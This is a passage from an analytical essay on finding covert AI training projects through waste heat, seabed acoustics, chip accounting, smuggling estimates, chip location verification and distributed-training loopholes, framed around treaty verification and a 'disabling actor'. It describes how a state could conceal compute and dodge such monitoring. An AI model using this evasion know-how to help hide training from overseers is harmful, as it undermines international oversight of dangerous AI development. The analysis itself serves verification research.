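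Generating power on site adds to the heat. A reactor turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so one that supplies 150 megawatts of electricity also releases about 300 megawatts of waste heat. With the heat from the computers, the site would have to get rid of about 450 megawatts. Gas turbines waste less, but at 40% efficiency, generating 150 megawatts takes about 850,000 cubic metres of gas a day, which in practice means a pipeline. Turbines also have exhaust stacks, like those that revealed the extra units at Colossus.

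Koopmanschap and Barten expect that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own power could make such plants look normal. A searcher would see the turbines just as easily but have less reason to suspect them.

### Heat seen from orbit

A large data centre releases a modest amount of heat compared with natural sources. The midday sun on a clear day delivers about 1,000 watts to each square metre of ground, so a data centre releasing 150 megawatts of heat matches the sunlight falling on 15 hectares, or about twenty football pitches. It stands out only because its heat comes from a small area and continues all night.

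Whether a satellite can detect waste heat depends largely on its resolution. The thermal sensor on Landsat, an American government satellite series, has pixels 100 metres across, or 10,000 square metres each. SatVu, a British company, offers thermal images with pixels 3.5 metres across, or about 12 square metres each. Suppose a chiller covers 25 square metres and is 20°C warmer than its surroundings. It would fill about two SatVu pixels and be obvious. It would cover only 0.25% of a Landsat pixel and raise the pixel's average temperature by about 0.05°C, too little to notice. A hundred chillers in the same pixel would raise it by 5°C, so Landsat may show a large site as a warm patch, but it can't show what is producing the heat.

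Even a sharp thermal image gives only a rough idea of how many megawatts equipment is handling, though it is better evidence of whether the equipment is running. Thermal sensors measure surface temperature, and the warm air that fans blow out is almost transparent to them. Cooling towers get rid of much of their heat by evaporating water, so they don't become very hot.

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises this use to investors. The company claims that its images reveal which substations and cooling units are active, and that they often show a data centre starting up days or weeks before its owner announces it. This would add to ordinary images, which show little change once the building is complete. However, the document is marketing material and gives no error rates. SatVu also claims that its monitoring works regardless of weather, whereas Teague and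 colleagues point out that cloud often blocks thermal satellites. SatVu's example is a "flagship data centre" in Rockdale, Texas, that belongs to a bitcoin mining company. The active substations and cooling equipment are visible, but the heat does not show whether the computers are mining bitcoin or training a model.

Comparing images from different times of day could narrow the search, because a data centre that runs constantly should stay within a small range of temperatures while most buildings warm up and cool down. But refrigerated warehouses and cryptocurrency mines also run constantly. Each SatVu scene covers only 16 square kilometres, and imaging all of China once would take about 600,000 scenes, so for now sharp thermal imaging is mainly useful for checking places that a searcher already suspects.

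Putting a data centre underground would hide its equipment but not remove the heat. Rock conducts so poorly that warmth spreads only several metres into it in a year, so the operator would have to bring nearly all the heat to the surface in air or water. Fans and compressors also make vibrations that ground sensors can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten describe these sensors as a way to confirm a suspected site rather than search for one, because the sensors have to be nearby.

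### A data centre on the seabed

Water can carry away far more heat than rock, and some people have suggested that a state could hide a data centre in the sea. Two projects show that computers can run there. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a steel capsule on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial capsules off Hainan. Both projects are tiny by the standards of AI training, with Microsoft's capsule drawing only 240 kilowatts.

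Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a frontier model in capsules on the seabed and whether anyone would notice. Their hypothetical cluster has the computing power of 100,000 H100s and draws 150 to 200 megawatts. The higher figure allows for newer, denser hardware. They assume each capsule draws about 2 megawatts, more than anyone has independently verified. The cluster would therefore need 75 to 100 capsules and would cover 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed.

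They start with heat. The warming of the water depends on how much of it flows past:

Warming = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the site × depth of the mixed layer)

A 200-megawatt site 100 metres wide would warm the water by about 0.3°C, assuming a mixed layer 10 metres deep and a slow current of 0.17 metres a second. Coastal currents are usually faster, which would reduce the warming, and sea-surface temperatures vary naturally by 0.3 to 0.5°C even in the steadier ocean basins. A thermal satellite would have a much better chance of detecting a site in calm water such as a lake, where the same method gives a rise of about 0.7°C for 150 megawatts, or 2.4°C in summer, when only the top layer mixes.

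Researchers have used satellites to follow warm water from a South Korean nuclear power station for up to 100 kilometres. But that station has a capacity of about 5,900 megawatts and releases its water at the surface from a single point. SatVu's sharper images would not help much at sea, because its sensor doesn't record the two longer-wavelength infrared bands needed to measure the absolute temperature of the sea surface. Scientists compare those bands to correct for moisture in the air.

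Sound travels further. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that the whole cluster would produce 127 to 147 decibels at one metre, on the scale used for underwater sound, which is quieter than their reference figure of 156 for an offshore wind turbine. Other noise in the sea would mask the hum once it fell below about 75 decibels. By a simple formula for how sound fades in shallow water, the hum could be detected 3 to 60 kilometres away. Teague and colleagues consider 5 to 20 kilometres more realistic because the seabed absorbs and scatters sound.

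A state's territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from its coast, so a foreign navy would probably have to place its microphones inside them without permission. America's network for tracking submarines would be little use, because it relies on a deep layer of the ocean that carries sound for hundreds of kilometres, and existing underwater data centres are in shallow coastal water. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies as a data centre, so someone would probably have to identify the source by scanning the seabed with sonar from an underwater vehicle, and an alert coastguard might detect the vehicle.

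Building and maintaining the cluster unnoticed would be much harder. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the heavy power cables that this cluster would need. Cable ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can help to find any that stop. The capsules would probably come from the few shipyards that can build large pressure hulls, and satellites can watch those shipyards too.

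Ships would keep returning to the site for maintenance. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same fault rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would be interrupted every half hour. Many repairs require someone to unplug, clean or replace a part by hand. An operator could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but Teague and colleagues think training would still take much longer.

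They conclude that searchers are much more likely to notice such a project while it is being built or maintained than by its heat or sound while it runs. But a cable that a state laid before anyone was watching, or as part of ordinary commercial work, might not stand out.

They also judge that a state evading a treaty would more likely build on land, either underground or in buildings that look like ordinary industry, because staff could reach the equipment and construction would attract less attention. This seems right, but they estimate a detection distance only for the underwater site. They say only that land sites may be easier to find once running. Iraq's enrichment plant at Tarmiya partly supports their view that a state would choose land, since American analysts had its buildings on file but did not know what they were for.

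### How fast the signature shrinks

All these calculations assume that a dangerous project needs roughly 100,000 H100s, but the number needed for any given level of capability is falling. Better algorithms and training data (algorithmic progress) reduce the computing a developer needs, and newer chips do more computing per unit of energy. Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of the leading AI supercomputers improved 1.34-fold a year between 2019 and 2025 (90% confidence interval: 1.25 to 1.43).

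Suppose that training a model to some fixed level of capability takes 150 megawatts today, and that the computing required falls threefold a year. If the length of the training run stays the same, the power required after *t* years is:

Power = 150 megawatts ÷ (3 × 1.34)^*t*

The power required would fall to 37 megawatts after one year, 9.3 after two and 2.3 after three. That is a drop from the electricity use of a city's homes to that of fewer than 2,000 American households.

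Smaller sites also have less distinctive cooling. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or large chiller plants, although its computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. That combination is unusual, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100e needs only the kind of chiller found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

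Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for reliable satellite detection at 10 megawatts, mainly because an image classifier by Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four misses are too few to set a precise threshold, and they accept that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents if the owner is actively concealing them.

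The calculation depends mostly on the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers have measured in several ways. A much-cited 2024 study found that the computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) restates as 2.83-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold from the prices companies charge to run open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives about 3.5-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post that collects such figures, quotes a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

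Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* examines how little computing later models needed to match a score an earlier model had reached. Its overall estimate is a roughly 60-fold reduction per year, though this is an average across capability levels with weights its author chose subjectively.

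The table applies these rates to the same starting point of 100,000 H100e and 150 megawatts, with energy efficiency improving 1.34-fold a year throughout.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Who gives this rate | Computing needed after three years | Power needed after three years | Time until power falls below 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 12,500 H100e | 7.8 MW | 33 months |
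| 3-fold | *The Price of Progress* | 3,700 H100e | 2.3 MW | 23 months |
| 4-fold | Amodei | 1,560 H100e | 1.0 MW | 19 months |
| 6-fold | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 460 H100e | 290 kW | 16 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, as a possibility | 100 H100e | 62 kW | 13 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI | Less than one H100e | 0.3 kW | 7 months |

After three years, the power needed ranges from several megawatts to less than a single H100 draws. The figure in the last row seems implausibly low, probably because a 60-fold rate can't continue for three years. But even the slowest rate brings the requirement below 10 megawatts in less than three years. Five of the eight weapons programmes described earlier stayed hidden for at least that long.

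The other assumptions matter less. If chips become 1.6 times as efficient each year, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates, the threefold case ends at 1.4 megawatts instead of 2.3. The starting point could be far too low, because nobody knows how much computing a catastrophic AI would take. But in the threefold case, a requirement ten times as large, 1,500 megawatts, would fall below 10 megawatts only about 20 months later than one of 150 megawatts.

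Estimates of how much capability improves each year on a fixed computing budget are uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found rates from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its scale, with a median of about 0.4. MIRI's high figure measures how quickly developers catch up with an existing capability, when they know it is possible and may be able to learn from the earlier model's outputs. A covert project trying to be first to a dangerous capability would have neither advantage, so the lower estimates probably suit it better. The higher ones become more relevant once someone else has built such a system.

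Small projects may also benefit less from new algorithms than the table assumes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that two innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, namely the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both help more as computing grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with an algorithm that doubles efficiency in a tiny training run but improves it a thousandfold in a huge one. If most progress is like this, much of the measured rate comes from developers using more computing each year, and a project that stayed small would progress more slowly.

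### When the frontier keeps growing

One reply to the shrinking calculation is that the most capable projects are getting larger. The computing used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year, and calculated that the largest would need 9 gigawatts by 2030 if the trends continued. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that spending on computing was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

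Better algorithms help large developers as well as small ones, and large developers can use the savings to train something more capable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this the "performance effect" and suggests that a searcher who cares only about the most capable AI at any given time may be able to concentrate on whoever has the most computing power. If the frontier starts at 150 megawatts and doubles each year, it reaches 1,200 megawatts after three years, which would make the leading project easier to detect. A copy of today's frontier model would by then need 2.3 megawatts in the threefold case.

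This is a strong reply for a state that fears a rival's lead, since a hidden site of 2.3 megawatts could not keep up with a project hundreds of times its size. It is much weaker if the danger lies in anyone reaching a certain level of capability at all. An AI that could help to kill millions of people would still be dangerous even if someone else had a better one, though the better one might help to defend against it. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that continued algorithmic progress could let developers train such an AI on small clusters that nobody monitors. In its extreme example, a single consumer GPU is enough and governments can no longer control AI through computing power.

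This reply has a further problem for a disabling actor, because a successful pivotal act would stop the visible frontier from growing. A surviving project would no longer have to compete with gigawatt data centres, and the computing it needed could keep falling. That fall would probably slow, with fewer researchers at work and no growing clusters to test new ideas on. But even if algorithms improved only twofold a year after the shutdown, a project that needed 150 megawatts on the first day would need less than 10 before the end of the third year.

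## Counting chips to infer missing computing power

A project too small to be noticeable by its power or heat still needs chips, which somebody had to make and sell. A searcher can therefore start from the factories and subtract:

Unaccounted chips = chips made − chips worn out or destroyed − chips in known places

Satellite images and informants can reveal particular projects, but they put no limit on how many others there might be. An accurate chip count would limit how much computing power those others could have. If a searcher knew that exactly 20,000 H100e were missing worldwide, all the undiscovered projects could have no more than that between them. The searcher still wouldn't know where any of the projects were, but might decide that projects this small were no threat.

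### The case for tracking chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking AI chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centres, mainly because several data centres can train one model together. A training run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, probably too little for satellites to detect reliably. A state that already had the chips could probably hide sites of this size, and a government determined to cheat could afford to split the work even if that made training 30% more expensive.

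Google has trained Gemini models across several data centres, but over its own very fast network. When *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* appeared, most of the evidence for training over slower links came from small experiments, so a training run split among 20 secret sites was still a forecast.

Chips are also closer than data centres are to what an AI treaty would regulate. More than 80% of the electricity data centres used in 2024 powered work other than AI, so inspectors who visited every large data centre would find no AI chips in most of them. Some of those buildings also hold classified government networks, which no state would want inspectors to see.

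Fewer than 20 factories make the world's AI chips, and five companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) design the large majority of them. Watching those factories is much easier than watching every building that might hold a few thousand chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how a treaty led by the United States and China could count chips to find missing computing power. Owners would have to declare their chips, and authorities would compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip designers and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Monitoring would cover all clusters above 10,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, and those above 100 by the hundredth. Covering clusters of 16 to 100 H100e would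 take up to two years.

Scher and colleagues rate supply chain tracking as very useful for checking on another state, even for clusters of 16 H100e, while they see no role for satellite images at 100 H100e or fewer. They argue that even a classified government programme has probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. But their plan assumes that governments cooperate. A disabling actor working alone could demand sales records only from companies under its own jurisdiction and would have to steal the rest.

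### Small errors in a large total

Outsiders have to estimate how many chips exist because manufacturers don't consistently publish their sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses financial reports, company statements and industry analysts' estimates. For Nvidia's chips, it works out the revenue from each type and uses estimated prices to infer how many the company shipped. Most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia, which has disclosed some totals, and least confident in those for Amazon.

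A government with access to company records could count chips much more accurately, but even a 5% error could hide all the computing power of a leading AI developer. The Decoder reported a world stock of 15 million H100e in January 2026, and 5% of that is 750,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that xAI, which it lists as SpaceXAI, was using about 615,000 H100e at the end of 2025 for all its research, training and services. OpenAI was using about 386,000 a year earlier.

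The count of chips in known places has an error of its own. Suppose that factories have made 15 million H100e and a searcher has located 14 million, and that each figure has an independent error of 5%. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

Error in the missing amount = √(750,000² + 700,000²) ≈ 1.03 million H100e

The searcher's best estimate is that one million H100e are missing, but the true figure could easily be zero or two million.

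The same percentage error represents more chips each year as the world's stock grows. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 and reached around 20 million H100 equivalents by May 2026. A 5% error is now one million H100 equivalents. If the stock tripled again, to 60 million, a 5% error would be three million. To keep the error to 750,000, a searcher would then need to be accurate to within 1.25%.

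If algorithms keep improving at the threefold yearly rate used in the power calculations, a project that needs 100,000 H100e today would need about 33,000 in a year. Ten such projects would fit within a 5% error in the estimated chip stock today, and 90 would fit a year later if the stock also tripled.

Public information on where chips are has a margin of error much larger than 5%. Epoch AI's map of data centres covers about 46% of the world's capacity, so more than half is unaccounted for even if nobody is hiding chips. Ownership records could quickly narrow this gap. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. All five are American, so the United States could require them to say where their chips are. But the other 29% of a stock of 15 million H100e is still more than four million.

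### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have long had a similar problem at plants that process material in bulk, as a liquid, powder or gas. They take the amount at the start of a period, add what came in, and subtract what went out and what remains at the end. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to the inside of pipes and tanks.

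The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. In January 2003 Japan announced that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had produced 206 kilograms less plutonium over 25 years than it should have, a shortfall of about 3%. That April, officials recalculated the shortfall as 59 kilograms, which is still enough for seven bombs. Nobody has shown that anyone took any of it.

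Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium in solution. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so an inspector with a complete register and access to every site could count them exactly and identify which ones were missing.

Errors in chip accounting come mainly from missing or false records, such as a register that places a chip in Malaysia when it is in Shenzhen. Random measurement errors partly cancel out over many measurements, but false records don't, because the people who make them all want to conceal chips. The nuclear inspectors also had access to the plant and the operator's records, while Epoch AI has to infer Nvidia's output from its revenue.

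### Chips smuggled to China

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can go missing. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025. This is a median estimate, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

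The estimate starts from a database of cases reported in indictments and investigative journalism from 2024 and 2025. The cases total nearly 300,000 H100e, though courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. The smallest involves a college student with six chips, and two cases make up almost 90% of the total. In the larger of these two, American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100e.

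In the other large case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. The 50,000 missing GPUs have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s. The discrepancy doesn't show where they went, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none reached China. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and says it complies with export law, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

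To estimate undetected smuggling, Epoch AI has to assume a detection rate. It uses a median of 25% and a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, although one of its notes puts the upper end at 60%. It bases these figures partly on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). At a 25% detection rate, the true total is four times what investigators have found, and at 10% it is ten times. After allowing for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, Epoch AI gets a median of about 530,000 H100e from this method.

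A second method starts from the Chinese black market. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 sellers of banned chips, and the New York Times found nearly 100. Epoch AI multiplies an estimated number of sellers by an estimated annual volume for each, generally about 200 to 12,000 chips. It adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, and gets a median of about 700,000 H100e.

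Epoch AI averages the two results, giving more weight to the first. The average has a narrower interval than either method alone, which is justified only if their errors are largely independent. Agreement with other published estimates is also weaker support than it appears, because the estimates are not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk started from that figure to estimate a total of 452,000 H100e through 2025, and Epoch AI based its black-market method on CNAS's.

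The interval is 1.3 million H100e wide, even though smuggling to China is only one of the ways chips go missing and journalists and prosecutors have investigated it for years. The estimate therefore can't rule out a hidden project too large for a disabling actor to safely ignore.

A smuggled chip also isn't evidence of a secret AI project. Smugglers hide the chips' route from American officials, but the buyers may be using them for ordinary business. Selling the chips isn't illegal within China, and one broker arranged a $120 million order for a company that makes electrical appliances.

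A secret project might also use no smuggled chips, because its owner could buy chips legally or rent them. Epoch AI's estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent outside China, a practice that was generally legal until recently. A chip count would correctly place these chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre, but it wouldn't show who was using them.

### Other gaps in the count

Chinese chip production is hard for foreigners to count. American officials can demand sales records from Nvidia but not from Huawei. Epoch AI has estimates for Huawei only from 2024 onwards and does not track some other makers. If a state understated the output of its own factories, it could build up a reserve of chips missing from foreign counts. Many of the methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* work only if nobody can produce AI chips in secret.

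Manufacturers have also sold millions of chips without any system for tracking them. Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia begin in 2022, and those for Google in 2023. Older chips add little to the total because sales have grown so fast. But chips probably last three to six years, so many of those sold in 2024 and 2025 will still work near the end of the decade.

Resale makes old records less reliable. A manufacturer may know its first customer but not the broker who buys the chips when that customer upgrades. An owner could also report working chips as broken and sell them secretly. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its total. This hardly affects an estimate of the world's computing power, but someone looking for missing chips would need evidence that each retired chip no longer works. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction, so that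 nobody can repair them and use them at an unmonitored site.

### Checking where chips are

Location verification would let a searcher check where a chip is without relying on sales records. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one method. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away and can't be in China.

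A smuggler could delay the reply, which would make the chip seem further away, but could not make the reply arrive sooner. Extracting the chip's secret key and putting it in another device near the server would be more useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers protecting this key the main security problem. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand a state's efforts, and note that owners of existing chips could refuse the software update. A chip that never goes online can't reply either. Its silence would be a reason to investigate, but a broken chip or one in storage would be silent too.

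As of early December 2026, American law did not require location verification. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require it for advanced AI chips sent abroad, with a deadline 180 days after enactment. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March 2026 version that allows a year and accepts other safeguards, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that owners could move chips before an inspection they expected. This is a weakness if officials choose audits over signals from the chips.

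The bill's prospects improved in December, when congressional leaders agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, as Maggie Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to vote on the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

An industry association that includes Nvidia had called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. According to Infobae, Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet the requirements but never put this in writing. The bill would not enable anyone to switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online.

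Nvidia already has a product, Fleet Intelligence, that can check the locations of its chips. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Fleet Intelligence is a small program on the customer's servers that sends information about the chips to an Nvidia service, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. It is neither a GPS tracker nor a remote off switch. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

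Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 GPUs at the time of the announcement, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. If those GPUs are as powerful on average as Megaspeed's missing ones, they amount to about 220,000 H100e, or roughly 1% of the world's stock. Neither Nvidia's new requirement nor the bill applies to chips that stay in the United States or to those that Huawei makes in China. A chip that reports from its approved address could still be used to train a secret model.

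## Projects inside known buildings, and the people who could reveal them

Even after mapping every data centre and locating every chip, a searcher would have to work out which ones an AI project was using. A data centre can have an owner, an operator that runs the computers or rents them out, and any number of customers whose programs run on them. A covert project may appear in the records only as a customer, perhaps under another name.

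### Owners, operators and users

Public sources often don't identify even a data centre's operator. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) catalogued 775 data centre projects outside the United States, some only planned. They could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which accounted for 36% of the investment. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, the figures were 48% and 25%.

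An unidentified operator isn't necessarily a secret one, because a news report on a new data centre may not mention who will run it. The sample also has gaps. The team began by asking an AI search tool whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", which probably favoured projects with government support. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, and their coverage of China is poor because some states deliberately underreport their computing projects.

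A government can learn more if it has legal power over the operator. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. American companies operated 18% of the projects in the sample, but those projects accounted for 48% of the investment. If investment is a fair guide to computing capacity, the United States could demand customer records for about half the sample's capacity.

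Those records would show who paid, for how many chips and for how long, but perhaps not what the chips were used for. Some AI chips offer confidential computing, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes as a way to run programs on rented machines without exposing them to the cloud provider. The customer named in the contract might also be renting for someone else.

Renting makes a project harder to disable as well as to identify. If an attacker destroys the building, the project can move to another provider, while the building's other customers lose their computers for no reason.

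### Secret purchases by a government

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced AI chips for American intelligence agencies. The article, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), says Congress still had to approve the money. The administration was already moving $800 million from other budgets to get some computing capacity sooner. A later AI-generated summary, OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns*, leaves out the need for congressional approval and calls the $9 billion an approved funding package.

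At the price of the servers in the Supermicro smuggling case, the $9 billion requested would buy about 500,000 H100e, more than OpenAI was using for all purposes at the end of 2024. The true number would be lower, because part of the money was for the power supply and liquid cooling that Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips need.

The agencies wanted to run models that companies had already built, and their classified networks lacked the chips that the newest versions of ChatGPT needed. Nothing in the article suggests that the agencies were secretly trying to build AGI. But a foreign analyst who learned only that American spies were buying half a million H100e could easily draw a more alarming conclusion, and the same chips could later train a model.

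Published budgets would not have revealed the request. Congress appropriated $78.1 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal year 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. A $9 billion purchase would be about 12% of that, but the government does not publish a breakdown that would show it. The Pentagon disclosed only the total for military intelligence, $30.9 billion, and kept all other details classified, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*. The public learned of the request because current and former officials talked to reporters.

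Companies announce some of the services they build for secret work. Amazon has launched a cloud for contractors' classified projects and offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, will run its cloud inside secure data centres for American intelligence and defence customers (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). These announcements show that the services exist, but not what customers use them for. The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Such records are much harder to get from a state without independent courts or newspapers.

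Private laboratories can also keep a model secret even when everyone knows where they train. Anthropic released its Mythos model in April 2026 to only a small number of government agencies, banks and other firms. Even the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, does not automatically see what American companies have built. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the agency seeks this access through a voluntary testing programme, and that its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The NSA and CIA are not allowed to gather intelligence inside the United States, so if the disabling actor were the American government, its best-equipped intelligence agencies could not legally investigate many of the leading projects.

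### Training across many small sites

A project might also avoid having any large site. Developers normally put their chips in one building because the chips must exchange results constantly over very fast connections. In distributed training, small groups of chips at separate sites each work on a different part of the data and combine their results over slower links. By Epoch AI's method, a site with 16 H100s draws about 27 kilowatts, much less than a typical supermarket. Satellite analysts and the electricity company would have little reason to single it out, and anyone who found it would see only a modest computer room.

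The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require owners to register clusters above 16 H100e and forbid them to train a model together on a network of smaller clusters. But the owner of one small site could deny that it belonged to such a network. The draft treated chips as a single cluster if the links between them carried more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than almost any internet connection to a home or ordinary business. Scher and colleagues assumed that training over slower connections would be impractical.

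MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) tests that assumption with a simulator based on published experiments. It concludes that the draft left a loophole, and proposes closing it by also covering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The loophole exists because some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. A chip with as much memory as an H100 but a third of its speed would count as a third of an H100e. Under the draft, an owner could have had 48 of these chips in one place without registering, while the memory limit would allow only 16.

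MIRI claims that this change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. The treaty would add other ways to catch an evader:

- Chip tracking from the start of the treaty would leave few chips for anyone to hide.
- Researchers who reported secret work would get incentives and legal protection.
- The United States and China could inspect sites at random or on suspicion, and might find evidence at one site that led to the others.

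The evader would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. If there were 20,000 sites and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of prompting a report in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. This is the best argument for MIRI's conclusion that the evader would be highly unlikely to keep the operation secret.

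The calculation assumes that each site gives an independent chance of discovery, but a small, loyal team could maintain many sites, and a technician might not know what the computers were for. The simulator also extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried.

A disabling actor would also have the problem that all three measures depend on the treaty. Without it, a room with 16 AI chips is legal almost everywhere, so few people would think to report it. Under the treaty, inspectors could spend months tracing the rest of the network from a report, and they would succeed if they stopped the training in time. An actor that planned to destroy the network in one strike would need to locate every site, or at least enough of them that the owner couldn't continue with the rest.

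### Soviet agents in the Manhattan Project

People inside a project can reveal its purpose, which is what a searcher most needs to learn about a rented cluster or an anonymous computer room. Pasechnik revealed Biopreparat's purpose. The Soviet Union had several sources inside the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the atomic bomb, while it was still under way.

The two most important spies were physicists, and both volunteered. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to England from the Nazis, was researching nuclear weapons when he told a German Communist Party leader that he had information for Soviet intelligence. He later joined the Manhattan Project in the United States and kept spying. Ted Hall was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. According to KGB records quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, he feared that the Soviet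 Union would otherwise face blackmail at a peace conference.

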